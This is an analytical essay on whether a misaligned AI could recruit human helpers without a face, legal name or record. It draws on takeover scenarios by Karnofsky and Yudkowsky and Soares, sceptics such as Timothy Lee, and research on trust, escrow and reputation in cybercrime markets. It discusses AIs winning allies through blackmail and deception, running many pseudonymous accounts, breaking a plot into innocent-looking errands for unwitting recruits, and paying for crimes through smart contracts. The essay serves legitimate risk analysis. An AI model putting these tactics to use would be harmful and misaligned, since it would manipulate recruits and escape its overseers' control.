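# Anonymity, credibility and trust as limits on an AI's ability to recruit people

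## Why an AI might need people, and what they would have to believe

An AI system can recruit people by asking or paying them to do things it cannot do itself. A recruit is someone who acts for another party in return for money, out of belief or affection, or to escape a threat. Harmless versions already exist. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes Rentahuman.ai, a website where software agents assign people physical tasks and pay them in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency, once the work is done. AI safety researchers worry about a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, recruiting people to help it against those developers or against the public.

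Several writers who expect such an AI to be dangerous largely assume that people would help it. A common doubt is that people would not take serious risks for an AI, which has no face, no legal name, no record that anyone can look up and no body to put in prison. The need for human help is a real check on a hostile AI only if it cannot win people over without these things.

### Where the need for people comes from

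Software runs on machines that somebody owns, and the owner can switch them off. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered how AIs might overcome this weakness in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Cold Takes. He assumed AI systems about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, and estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He then supposed that the copies coordinated against humanity. They would need property and servers safe from shutdown, and he lists human allies as one way to get them. Allies could rent servers and acquire buildings in their own names, and the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger because the property would officially belong to a person.

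Karnofsky suggests that AIs could win human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. He thought threats might even win over political leaders and the heads of the companies that run the AIs. Besides recruiting people, AIs might deceive a company about what its own servers are doing, or defend territory with military equipment they already operate. He describes all this as "necessarily speculative", and he does not explain why an ally would believe the promises. He answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by comparing them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, who he says ought to worry us even if they could attack civilization only through the Internet. The analogy is persuasive about skill and numbers, but it does not explain why anybody on Earth would work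 for them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar claim about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI could get outside help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking". They think it might need very few people, perhaps a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. According to The Spectator, the book says a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the book's story of how an AI wins "isn't a prediction".

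Two of their examples bear on trust in different ways. The crime boss who runs an empire from a prison cell shows that a person can direct others without being present. But he went into prison with a name, a history and subordinates who could punish disobedience on his behalf, and a new AI has none of these. The other example is GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI withdrew in part because it flattered users. Large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers. GPT-4o had no face or human past, and people knew that they were dealing with an AI. But they only complained on its behalf, which took a few minutes and put them in no danger. The example is decent evidence that people grow attached to an AI, but weak evidence that they would commit a crime for one.

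### The sceptics

Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) describes an argument that the journalist Timothy B. Lee made in Vox that year. Lee argued that relationships matter more than intelligence in gaining power, noting that scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies do not run societies. Any plausible plan to take over the world would need thousands of people to cooperate, he wrote, and a computer would be no better than a human scientist at enlisting them for an evil plot.

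Lee returned to the subject in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He expects AI to progress fast enough to take the danger seriously, but he thinks the argument fails at the step from intelligence to power, because a rogue AI would start with a massive material disadvantage against governments and large corporations. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, and none of them ended up with significant political power. The review is not specifically about recruitment, but the example is relevant because these men worked for people who had offices, budgets and armies. Lee also notes that people can ask other AI models for advice, which someone who receives a strange offer could do.

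*A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay replying to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives the fuller sceptical account of how an AI would recruit people. It argues that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers through personal presence, oratory and their own accomplishments, and that it is unclear how an AI communicating by text or video would inspire the same loyalty. The AI could use a human front man, but would then depend on him to keep its followers loyal. It could also use bribes and threats, but successful leaders have not mainly relied on these, and governments can freeze money. The essay also questions where an AI would learn to manage people, a skill that humans develop over years of dealing with each other and that many intelligent people never learn well.

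The objection about skill has weakened the most, since conversation is now the main thing many AI systems do. The objection about loyalty holds for the enterprises in its examples, which needed armies, but it has less force when an AI needs someone to steal a single document. Smugglers and employers routinely get work from people who feel no loyalty to them. The worry about the front man applies at any scale, because a helper who knows the secret can sell it or take over the scheme. The essay rightly does not treat any of these problems as necessarily insurmountable.

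Much therefore depends on how many people the AI needs. The University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot* describes a model by the physicist David Robert Grimes of how likely a conspiracy is to be exposed, given its size and the time that passes. Grimes based his leak rate on three real conspiracies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, and chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators. He arrived at about four chances in a million per person per year. At that rate, a plot of 3,000 people has roughly a 6% chance of exposure over five years (3,000 × 5 × 0.000004 = 0.06). NSA staff, however, are vetted employees with careers to lose, and strangers hired online would surely talk more. If they talked a hundred times as often, a plot of 3,000 would last ten months on average, while a plot of two would still have less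 than a 1% chance of exposure in five years. Lee's objection is therefore strong against a scheme that needs thousands of knowing participants, but nearly irrelevant to the couple of assistants that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Trust, names and costly signs

Trust is how likely a person thinks it is that another party will do what it says, when the person cannot check or enforce this in advance. It depends on the promise, so someone may trust a courier with a parcel but not with a secret. People need less trust when they can check. A seller who counts the cash before handing over the goods does not need to trust the buyer to pay.

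People often confuse three ways of hiding one's identity when dealing with others. Anonymity means having no lasting identity, as when a message arrives from an account that its owner will never use again. A pseudonym is a lasting name with no link to a legal identity, and it can carry a reputation, which is what others know of its holder's past conduct. Impersonation is a false claim to be a particular person or kind of party, such as a human being or a licensed company. An anonymous party loses nothing by cheating, while a pseudonymous seller with five years of satisfied customers loses the reputation built over those years. An impersonator benefits from trust that belongs to somebody else until the truth comes out. An AI could in principle do any of the three, so "has no name" describes an AI that writes from throwaway accounts but not one that has traded under the same handle for a year.

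A costly sign is evidence of trustworthiness that an impostor would find too expensive to fake. Suppose that being believed is worth G to either an honest party or an impostor, and that the sign costs the honest party h and the impostor f. If h < G < f, only the honest party gains by giving the sign. For example, a trader might leave a $5,000 deposit that he forfeits if he cheats. An honest trader gets the deposit back, so it costs him almost nothing. A cheat who hopes to make $3,000 would lose $2,000 overall.

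Easily generated text, images and voices lower f for many signs, including fluent letters, photographs and friendly phone calls. This helps an AI that wants to fake these signs, until people stop believing them. Other signs are still hard to fake. For example, an AI can show that it is capable by solving a hard problem on request, which an incompetent impostor cannot do.

### What the recruit has to believe

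A person considering a risky job for an unknown party has to hold four beliefs with some confidence.

- **The pay will come.** The recruit usually works first and collects afterwards, and cannot complain to a court about an unpaid crime.
- **The recruiter is competent.** A bad plan gets the recruit arrested even if everyone involved is sincere.
- **The offer is not a trap.** It might come from the police, from an employer testing its staff, or from a fraudster who wants the recruit's own money.
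- **The purpose is acceptable.** People who would cheat an insurer may refuse to hurt a child, and many refuse to cheat anyone.

Anonymity damages some of these beliefs more than others. It does little harm to the belief that the recruiter is competent, because a recruiter can demonstrate competence over a text channel. It does the most harm to the belief that there is no trap, because an undercover officer and a genuine anonymous recruiter send the same kind of message. The harm also depends on whether the recruit is witting (knows what the task is for). An unwitting recruit who thinks he is delivering a replacement part has no reason to suspect a trap or ask about the purpose. Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, as quoted in *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, uses a helper who "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

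### A simple model of acceptance

A short inequality ties the beliefs together. Let W be the pay on offer and p the chance, in the recruit's own estimate, that it will arrive. Let c be the value of the recruit's time, q the chance that the authorities catch the recruit or that the offer is a trap, and L the loss the recruit suffers in that event. The recruit accepts when the expected pay exceeds the expected cost:

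pW > c + qL

Dividing by W shows that the offer is worth taking when p is at least (c + qL)/W. The value of p reflects how strongly the recruit believes he will be paid. Doubts about competence and suspicion of a trap both raise q. Distaste for the purpose has no term of its own, so it is simplest to add it to c as the extra money the recruit would want for doing something he dislikes.

If an errand pays $25, takes $10 worth of time and carries no risk, the recruit needs p, the probability of being paid, to be above 10/25, or 0.4. He can sensibly say yes even if he thinks the stranger probably won't pay. If a theft pays $500,000 and takes almost no time, but carries a 0.2 chance of a disaster that would mean a $2 million loss (prison, a career, a family's income), the expected loss is $400,000, so he needs p above 0.8.

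The second case is worse for the recruiter than it looks, because p and q are not independent. If the offer is a trap, the recruit won't be paid. If the whole 0.2 is suspicion of a trap, p can't exceed 0.8, and the recruit turns the offer down even if he is certain that a genuine recruiter would pay in full.

An obvious remedy is to offer more:

| Offer | Pay W | Risk q | Lowest p that suffices |
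|---|---|---|---|
| Errand (time cost $10) | $25 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Theft (loss $2 million) | $500,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Theft, more suspicious recruit | $500,000 | 0.25 | 1.0, so no promise is enough |
| Theft, double the pay | $1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Theft, double the pay and double the suspicion | $1,000,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Doubling the pay halves the trust required if the recruit's suspicion, q, stays the same. But a larger offer may raise q, because a million dollars from an unknown sender is the sort of thing a fraudster or an undercover officer would offer. If c is near zero and doubling the pay also doubles q, the recruiter gains nothing. A higher offer then helps only if q rises by a smaller proportion than the pay. A large promise is also harder to believe than a small one, so p may fall as W rises.

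The inequality also shows how much Karnofsky's "genuine promises" require a recruit to believe. If the reward arrives only after the AIs have won, he has to believe that they will win and that they will then keep their word. If he thinks they have a one in ten chance of winning, and a one in two chance of keeping the promise if they do, p is 0.05. The reward would then have to be worth more than $8 million to him to justify the same $400,000 expected loss. Someone who already thinks the AIs are going to win would need much less, so recruits of this type would probably be people with unusual beliefs about the future.

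For blackmail, W is the value of escaping the threat, and p is the chance that the blackmailer will leave the victim alone afterwards. Blackmail therefore also requires the victim to trust the blackmailer to some degree.

The model assumes that people weigh money and prison in exact proportion, but most do not. Many would refuse a one-in-five chance of ruin for any amount of money, while a person with a debt due on Friday may accept far worse odds than the model would predict. Someone with a grudge against an employer might want to do the job anyway, which makes c negative.

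### The argument in premises

The doubt about AI recruiters can now go into a form that evidence can test.

1. An AI that acted against its developers or the public would need people.
2. People give risky help only to those they trust.
3. Trust of that kind rests on a face, a name, a record and accountability.
4. An AI has none of these.

Therefore an AI can recruit people only for trifles.

Premise 1 determines how much the conclusion matters, though it does not help to prove it. If an AI can get what it wants by hacking or by operating robots, its failure to recruit people protects nobody. Lee supports the premise, writing that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a weaker version, in which the dependence is brief and a few people are enough. Testing the premise would mean finding where AI-run operations actually stall for lack of a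 person, and how many people it takes to get them going again.

Evidence that people regularly run serious risks for parties they have no reason to trust would count against Premise 2. In the model, the recruit needs a high p, which can rise because he trusts the recruiter or because he can verify the money. The premise also describes what people in general do, while a recruiter needs only the exceptions. If one person in 100,000 would say yes, a million approaches would find about ten. But if one in a thousand went to the police, the same approaches would also produce about a thousand complaints, so approaching people in bulk is a poor method for anything that has to stay secret.

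The Spectator describes a 2002 experiment that seems to count against premise 2. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, with nothing of value to offer. At least two gatekeepers opened the box. But the gatekeepers knew they were playing a game with a human, and they had very little to lose by opening the box. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about persuasion over a text channel but hardly any about risk.

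Premise 3 is the one that other fields can test best. Anonymous criminal markets are an obvious place to look, because strangers there send money to sellers who have neither a face nor a legal name. The premise is also distinct from the weaker claim that trust rests on the *appearance* of a face and a name. The Spectator reports that a chatbot called Big Sis Billie convinced an elderly man from New Jersey to leave home to meet "her" in New York. He fell in the dark on the way to his train and died after three days in intensive care. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that an invented person can be enough to persuade someone to travel to a meeting.

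Premise 4 is true of an AI system when it starts running. Later it could build a record by completing jobs under one name, and a person or company could represent it publicly and give it legal standing. Accountability is harder to establish because nobody can sue the system or send it to prison, though a recruit in a criminal scheme could hardly sue a human recruiter either. The most direct evidence will come from studies in which AI agents hire people, and from how those people respond once they learn that an AI is hiring them.

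The "trifles" in the conclusion are jobs whose expected loss, qL, is close to zero in the recruit's estimate, but such jobs can still have serious effects. A person who carries a box across town for $25 needs p above 0.4 whether the box holds books or stolen equipment, as long as he doesn't know which. Even if all four premises hold for witting recruits, an AI that can divide a serious plan into such errands would still have people to work for it.

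## How people without names build a reputation in criminal markets

Online criminal markets test whether trust needs a face and a legal name, because buyers and sellers there usually know each other only by nickname and can't take a dispute to court. In *Trust in the world of cybercrime*, the sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus (2012) pointed out that these criminals can neither judge a partner nor easily retaliate if cheated. He wrote that they still "collaborate quite widely", although one would expect them to work alone.

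In *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?*, Lusthaus (2018) draws on interviews with former cybercriminals and attributes cooperation among cybercriminals to reputation, appearance, performance and enforcement. The first three are ways of deciding whom to trust. Enforcement means monitoring partners, binding them in advance or punishing them, and it can partly replace trust. The fullest account is Lusthaus (2025), *The Cybercrime Industry*, which is based on court documents, forum archives and interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former offenders in 20 countries. The offenders had retired or been caught, so the sample doesn't include active criminals.

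### What makes a stranger believable

Reputation begins with repeated dealings. Ivan, a former malware trader from Eastern Europe (interviewees' names are pseudonyms), told Lusthaus that after a few successful deals a partner was unlikely to disappear, because he would make more money by carrying on. This reasoning can apply to an anonymous partner, as long as he keeps the same nickname and wants future business. Jonas, a malware developer, remembered that customers were much more aggressive towards him before he had a track record. Dave, a former spammer who now works in legitimate industry, said that companies with contracts had cheated him more often than criminals had.

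To find new partners, Scott, a former offender from North America, preferred to ask people he already worked with. He used forums as a last resort because of the cheats there. In a forum with thousands of members, most have no acquaintance in common who could recommend them to each other, so forums keep shared records. They publish scores, let customers leave comments on a seller's page and set aside sections for naming cheats. Scott read the comments with some care and gave more weight to those written by people he knew.

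The history of these markets suggests that the records matter. In the 1990s most online criminals worked alone or cooperated very little. Cooperation grew around the turn of the millennium, when forums replaced chat rooms as the main meeting places. Lance, a veteran of that period, said that chat rooms kept no record, so users couldn't get a feel for a buyer or seller. Businesses were also putting far more data and money online then, which would have drawn in more criminals anyway, so the forums probably explain only part of the growth.

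Appearance covers whatever a nickname reveals about the person using it. A review of Lusthaus's book *Industry of Anonymity* on LSE Blogs lists signs that criminals look at, including writing style, fluency in a language, time spent online and e-books published to demonstrate expertise. Newcomers also use veterans' slang to seem experienced. A language model can easily fake most of these signs, but not time spent online, because posting faster than a person doesn't make an account any older.

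Some criminals look further by comparing posts made under the same nickname in different places, and a few break into other users' email accounts to find out more. An AI that invented a past would have to make it consistent everywhere a suspicious partner might look.

One way to build a reputation is through performance, which means passing a test. Darkode, an English-language forum for skilled cybercriminals that police closed in 2015, interviewed applicants who had no member to vouch for them and published the interviews for members to read. Hack Forums, a larger and less exclusive site, has a type of contract that gives a trusted user a free copy of a product in return for a review. An AI would do well at tests like these, but they show only competence, and a competent partner can still cheat.

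A strong enough reputation can also carry over from one place to another. When a leading cybercriminal known as J.P. Morgan joined Darkode, he broke some of the forum's published rules. Some members wanted the rules applied, but the administrators overruled them, relying on the record he had built elsewhere under a nickname.

### Getting started with no record

A newcomer needs a record to get customers but can't build one without them. Economists call this the cold-start problem. In a study of underground forums, Marti Motoyama and colleagues found that new users needed more than 50 posts and more than 30 private messages before their first trade.

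Exclusive forums let newcomers rely on the reputation of existing members. They commonly require two members to vouch for an applicant, and some make the sponsors compensate anyone the newcomer cheats. Darkode required only one sponsor. In the research that Lusthaus summarises, Benoît Dupont and colleagues examined 344 introductions on Darkode and found that more than 90% mentioned the sponsor. About 95% of the applications with a known outcome succeeded, so most of the selection probably happened before anyone applied. The four administrators had issued 38% of the invitations. An AI that wanted to join would have to win over one well-placed member, whom almost everybody else would know only by a nickname.

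Newcomers to open forums have to establish themselves on their own. In *Breaking the Ice*, Marjanov, Ioannidis and colleagues studied how they did this on Hack Forums, where the administrators introduced formal contracts in June 2018 and made them compulsory in March 2019. One member writes down what each side owes, and the other accepts or refuses. Everyone can see who the parties are and how the contract ended, but outsiders can read the terms only if the member who wrote them makes the contract public.

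The researchers analysed 343,921 contracts from June 2018 to November 2022. About 71% were between members who had never dealt with each other. Only about 5% of contracts were public, and these were concentrated early in members' careers. Most members switched to private contracts by their second deal. The parties completed 49.5% of the public contracts and 40.2% of the private ones. Many of the rest were offers that the other side refused or let expire, so the low completion rates don't measure fraud. Members formally disputed fewer than 1% of contracts.

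Whether publishing a contract makes the deal more likely to succeed is less clear, because members chose which contracts to publish. The advantage of public contracts disappeared when the researchers controlled for the number of contracts each party had already made, but remained when they controlled instead for the number each had completed. The evidence that newcomers publish contracts to win trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that publishing them causes deals to succeed.

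Established sellers preferred private contracts. Of the public contracts that buyers offered them, 27.7% were refused, cancelled or left to expire, compared with 11.5% of the private ones. One likely reason is that public terms can be evidence of a crime. In a sample of 2,500 public contracts, the largest group (30%) were exchanges of cryptocurrency, and only 12% were for plainly malicious goods or services. An AI could similarly build a good record by publishing the terms of a $25 errand, but it could hardly do the same with a theft.

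Other research on Hack Forums found that newcomers begin with low-value contracts, which are easier to complete. This would suit an AI recruiter, which could hire people for small lawful jobs and pay them promptly. But its record would then show only that it pays small sums for small jobs. Someone considering a serious crime would want to know whether it pays large sums and what happened to earlier recruits when something went wrong.

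### Ratings, and how many traders cheat

In a field experiment on eBay, a legal market, an experienced seller offered identical goods through an established account and a new one, and buyers were willing to pay 8% more to the established account. Przepiorka (2017) noted that researchers had so far established the effect of reputation only under favourable conditions, because most online markets operate within working legal systems. The article concludes that reputation also promotes cooperation in a cryptomarket, an online drug market that takes payment in cryptocurrency. A study of Silk Road, one of the first such markets, found that ratings filtered out bad traders and that new users had to establish a reputation before their first trade.

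Ratings become less informative as a market matures. In one study of underground forums, more than 80% of ratings were positive, and in another, more than 98% were. This is partly because cheats leave and honest traders stay, as intended, but when most ratings are positive, the remaining traders are hard to tell apart.

Ratings can also be false. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dark Side of Reputation* (2019) argues that dishonest traders will fake the signals of a good reputation and still keep the gains from cheating. Hack Forums users traded reputation openly, and these trades made up 10% of the sampled public contracts. An AI running fifty accounts could have them praise one another without paying anybody. Scott gave weight to comments from people he knew, which is a good defence but works only for someone who already knows people in the market.

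The pessimistic view of these markets comes from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Marjanov and colleagues illustrate it with stolen card data. Suppose a fresh set is worth £4,000 to the seller and £5,000 to a buyer, a stale set is worth £1,500 and £3,000, and 60% of sets are stale. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most £3,800, the average value to him. Nobody with a fresh set will sell at that price, so the buyer realises that only stale sets remain and won't pay more than £3,000.

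Anonymous job offers could follow the same pattern. Suppose a job costs a recruit $1,000 in time and risk. A recruiter he trusts completely needs to offer slightly more than $1,000. If only four in ten anonymous offers are genuine and he can't tell which, an honest anonymous recruiter has to offer more than $2,500. Cheats can match any offer because they never intend to pay, so a higher offer doesn't show that a recruiter is honest. An honest AI would have to pay more because other anonymous recruiters cheat.

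Lusthaus and Dupont found 160 disputes that they could classify in the archive of Darkode, a market that vetted its members. The most common complaint, made in 35 of them, was that a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. Only 12 involved a buyer who took the goods without paying in full, probably because many sellers demanded payment in advance. The median loss was $300 and the largest was $18,000. More than half of the accused were guests, the lowest rank, and only about 7% held the rank of Level 1 or above. One possible explanation is that people with a reputation to lose behave better. Lusthaus suggests another, that junior members may not have dared to accuse senior ones.

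Nobody knows how many deals on Darkode went smoothly, so the 160 disputes can't show how often people cheated. Lusthaus's interviewees accepted some fraud as part of doing business. Scott said that "you are always taking a bit of a risk or gamble".

### When a good name keeps its holder honest

Ivan's reasoning about motives can be written as a condition. Let π be the profit on an ordinary deal. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the chance that there will be another deal, reduced a little if the trader prefers money now to money later. If he stays honest he can expect πδ from the next deal, πδ² from the one after that, and so on. The sum of the series is πδ/(1−δ), which is the value of his good name. If cheating would end all future business, he stays honest when

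πδ/(1−δ) > G

where G is the extra money that he would make by cheating on the deal in front of him.

With a profit of $200 a deal and δ = 0.95, the name is worth 200 × 0.95/0.05 = $3,800. The result depends heavily on δ:

| Chance of another deal (δ) | Further deals expected | Value of the name at $200 a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | $200 |
| 0.80 | 4 | $800 |
| 0.90 | 9 | $1,800 |
| 0.95 | 19 | $3,800 |
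| 0.99 | 99 | $19,800 |

Suppose the trader in the $3,800 row sells goods for $1,000 that cost him $800, and customers pay in advance. If he kept the money and sent nothing, he would save $800, which is much less than his name is worth. On a $10,000 order he would save $8,000, so he would gain by cheating. He starts to gain when an order exceeds $4,750, because the goods then cost him more than $3,800. A record of a hundred honest deals at $1,000 is therefore good evidence about the next $1,000 deal but poor evidence about a $10,000 one. Criminals seem to understand this. Scott used a $30,000 purchase as his example when he explained why people pay a third party to hold the money.

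The condition assumes that a cheat loses all future profits, which isn't true if he can start again under another name. Suppose buyers distrust newcomers, so a seller with a new name earns nothing on his first ten deals and then $200 a deal as before. The cheat loses only the profit from ten deals, worth about $1,525 to him at δ = 0.95. If buyers trusted new names immediately, he would lose nothing and would have no reason to stay honest.

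Suspicion of newcomers gives an established name its value. If a forum trusted strangers, cheats could start again under a new name without penalty. Honest newcomers face the same suspicion, and it is difficult to spare them without also sparing the cheats. Entry fees work in a similar way. Lusthaus mentions fees as low as $100, which he thinks may be enough to keep out inexperienced applicants.

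### An AI with many names and one purpose

An AI could meet some of these requirements more easily than a person can. A program can write fifty posts and thirty messages in minutes, while a person needs days. It can also keep an account active for two years while running two hundred others. Completed deals are harder because they require a real product or real money. An AI that sells code or translations could supply the product itself, but one that hires people would need a budget.

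A stock of old names also weakens the incentive to be honest. If an AI cheats under one name and has another of equal age and standing, it loses only what it takes to build up a replacement. The remaining risk is that someone connects the names. On Darkode, 24 of the 160 disputes were general warnings that a member was unreliable, and the grounds for these included using multiple identities. Accounts run by one system may share habits of phrasing or timing that reveal the connection.

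An AI system may also have a low discount factor, δ, because it may not expect to last long. Its developers can retrain it, replace it or switch it off. If it makes one deal a month and thinks it has a one in five chance each month of being gone before the next, δ is at most 0.8, and at $200 a deal its name is worth no more than $800. A recruit who knew this would trust it less than a human trader with the same record. An AI whose successors would inherit its name and care about its reputation would have a higher δ, but a stranger would find it very hard to check whether that was true.

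The difficulty is greatest for an AI that is recruiting for one decisive act. Lusthaus quotes the economist Douglass North, who wrote that cooperation is hard to sustain when there is "an endgame". The recruiter's name loses its value at the last deal. If a recruit knows which job is the last, he expects the recruiter to break its word on that job, so he refuses it. The recruiter then has no reason to behave well on the job before, so he refuses that one too, and so on back to the first. In practice the recruit doesn't know which job is the last, so he may go on trusting the name until the job that matters.

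A recruit can't tell from a recruiter's record whether the recruiter plans to cheat later. Suppose the recruit thinks a name is equally likely to belong to an honest recruiter or to a careless cheat who breaks his word on one job in ten. A careless cheat has about a 4% chance of getting through thirty jobs without defaulting, so after thirty clean jobs the recruit can put the chance that he is dealing with one at about 4%. But if the alternative is a patient cheat, who will break his word only on the decisive job, the odds are still even after thirty jobs, because an honest recruiter would have the same record. The recruit would then be about 50% sure of being paid, and the $500,000 theft described earlier would require him to be more than 80% sure.

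Human criminals also retire, get arrested or take the money and leave. The administrators of one drug market disappeared with $12 million of their users' money in 2015. Dupont and colleagues, however, found that average ratings in such markets fall over time because of an influx of new users with no record, not because highly rated members run off with the money. Most traders with a good name apparently keep using it, but they trade to earn an income, unlike an AI with a single aim.

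Such an AI would not necessarily cheat recruits out of their pay. If it has plenty of money, or expects money to be worthless once it has succeeded, it has little reason not to pay. A recruit has more reason to worry about promises that are harder to keep, such as getting him out of the country or warning him that the police are close. A record of prompt payment is very weak evidence that the recruiter will keep these promises, and no evidence that it is telling the truth about the job's purpose.

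The best-known example of a persona used to build trust over years comes from open-source software, where volunteers often maintain programs that large companies depend on. According to reports in 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan worked for about two years on xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, and earned the right to publish new versions. Versions released in early 2024 contained a hidden back door, which an engineer noticed before most systems had installed them. Because Jia Tan had done useful work for years, the other volunteers could not tell Jia Tan from an honest contributor.

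The Jia Tan case is strong evidence that someone known only by a name and a track record can gain real power from people who have never met them. It is weaker evidence about recruiting people who know they are helping with a crime, because Jia Tan never had to ask the volunteers to commit one. They thought they were accepting help with a dull job and saw little risk in it.

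## Payment that a stranger can check

A recruiter's good reputation gives a recruit little protection on the largest job or the last one, when the recruiter has the most to gain by cheating. The recruiter's character hardly matters if he arranges the pay as a credible commitment, a promise that other people can see he is unable to break or has no reason to break. A message promising $10,000 next week is not a credible commitment. The plainest example is money that the recruit already holds, because the recruiter would have to take it back.

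### Four ways to secure the pay

Paying in advance removes the recruit's doubt about the money but shifts the risk to the recruiter. An anonymous recruiter can't sue someone who takes the money and does nothing. The two sides can limit this risk by splitting the job. If they divide a $1,000 job into ten parts and the recruiter pays after each one, neither side ever has more than $100 at stake. This works for translations or deliveries, but not for a password, because the recruit hands it over all at once and then has nothing left to withhold.

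A recruiter can leave a deposit with someone else, which he forfeits if he cheats. *Dynamics on Hacking Forums*, by Searchlight Cyber, a company that monitors criminal sites, describes how the forum Exploit shows each member's deposit on his profile. One member had deposited bitcoin worth about $2,400, and another about $944,400. The deposits serve only to show how much a member would lose by cheating. If the administrator upholds a complaint and the member refuses to put things right, the forum bans him and repays the victim from the deposit.

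A deposit deters only frauds worth less than the expected penalty. If the administrator catches half of all cheats, a $10,000 deposit costs a cheat $5,000 on average. One deposit also covers every deal its owner makes, so a member who cheats twenty people out of $1,000 each in one week gains $20,000 and loses at most $10,000.

In escrow, a third party holds the pay until the work is done, so the recruit knows the money exists and the recruiter knows the recruit can't get it early. The third party can also be a program.

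| Arrangement | Who bears the risk | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in advance | The recruiter | The recruit keeps the money and does nothing |
| Deposit | The recruit, for anything above the deposit | The deposit is too small, or the arbitrator is unfair |
| Escrow with a third party | Both sides | The holder steals the money or misjudges the work |
| Escrow run by a program | Both sides | The program pays on a bad rule or false data |

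### An escrow deal, step by step

Cybersixgill, another company that tracks criminal forums, describes escrow between a buyer and a seller. For a recruiter and a recruit, the deal would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the job, the price and what will count as finishing it.
2. The recruiter sends the money, say $10,000, to the holder.
3. The holder confirms to the recruit that it has arrived.
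4. The recruit does the work.
5. The recruiter accepts the result, or the holder checks it himself.
6. The holder pays the recruit and keeps a fee.

Between steps 2 and 6, the holder could keep the money. At step 5, someone has to decide whether the recruit did the work, and that person may be dishonest, careless or unable to tell.

Criminals still use escrow widely. B2B Cyber Security's *Darknet without honor* reports an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, which found more than a million messages mentioning escrow on dark web networks between 2020 and 2022, or 14% of all messages about business. Escrow holders charged between 3% and 15%. Many forums ban members who refuse to use escrow, according to Searchlight Cyber, and other members treat a refusal as a warning sign.

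An escrow holder can judge the work most easily when he can try out the goods. Even then, sellers have tricked holders with products that barely worked and did not match the description. The forum XSS offers automated escrow, which users suspect of skipping the check, and a manual service for sensitive deals above $50,000. Searchlight Cyber adds that nobody can verify some trades at all. Much of what an AI might want from a recruit is similarly hard to verify. A holder can test a password, but he can't easily tell whether a guard looked the other way or a clerk has kept quiet.

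If the two sides disagree, many forums let an administrator decide. Cybersixgill says that the accuser normally has to prove his case, and that an arbitrator may ban an accuser whose evidence is unconvincing. A cheated buyer can show a screenshot of his payment, but a recruit who claims his fee for a theft has to show an anonymous administrator that he committed it. Police officers and researchers also pose as members of these forums, so his evidence could be used to convict him.

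### Holders who kept the money

The Kaspersky analysis found a post accusing one escrow holder of withholding $170,000 over four deals. Cybersixgill describes a warning about a scam site whose escrow service was fake. These are isolated accusations by criminals, and they don't show how often holders steal.

The evidence from drug markets is better, because a whole market's closure is hard to hide. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) describes how two of these markets ended. As mentioned earlier, Evolution closed suddenly in March 2015 and its operators took the money in escrow. Agora, which then became the largest market, announced that August that it would close and returned its users' funds. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) cites a count of 88 such platforms between 2011 and 2015, most of them very small and short-lived. Police closed some, including Silk Road.

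The formula for the value of a good name also applies to holders. Suppose customers trade $1 million a month, the operator takes 5%, and he holds about two weeks' trade, or $500,000, at any time. Ignoring his costs, he earns $50,000 a month. If δ is the chance that he will still be in business next month, his future fees are worth 50,000 × δ/(1−δ), which equals $500,000 when δ is about 0.91. He therefore gains by running off with the money if he thinks the police have more than about a 9% chance of closing him down each month. The FBI had seized the servers of many large markets in November 2014, four months before Evolution closed, so fear of arrest may have contributed to the closure. Agora's operators faced similar temptations and paid everyone back, so the formula does not reliably predict what a holder will do.

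Some sellers on these markets insisted that buyers release the money before the goods arrived. This turned escrow back into payment in advance, but it also protected the seller if the market vanished. A recruit has less room to protect himself than a drug buyer, who can spread his money over many small orders. If the recruit is hired for a single theft, one party holds his whole fee at once.

### Programs that hold the money

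A smart contract can hold a payment in place of a person who might be dishonest. It is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers so that no single owner can alter it. The contract can pay out the money when its conditions are met, and in most cases not even its author can change it once it is stored there.

Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs of almost any kind, launched in July 2015. In *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), Juels, Kosba and Shi asked whether such programs, known as contracts, could pay for crimes. They called a contract "commission-fair" if it guaranteed either both the crime and the payment or neither. They concluded that such contracts were possible in principle for leaking secret documents, for stealing the digital keys that prove a website's identity, and for physical crimes reported in the news. Ethereum could already support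 the contracts for leaks. Those for key theft needed modest additions to Ethereum, and those for physical crimes needed reliable digital news feeds, which were then at an early stage.

The program would appeal to criminals because they could do without reputation systems and middlemen, both of which police infiltrate. But it has to be able to check that the crime succeeded. In the simplest contract for a stolen key, the victim could cancel the key and collect the reward himself, because the program would pay anybody who supplied the right key. Juels and colleagues designed a version that avoids this. They gave no security proof for physical crimes, because that would have required a model of the physical world.

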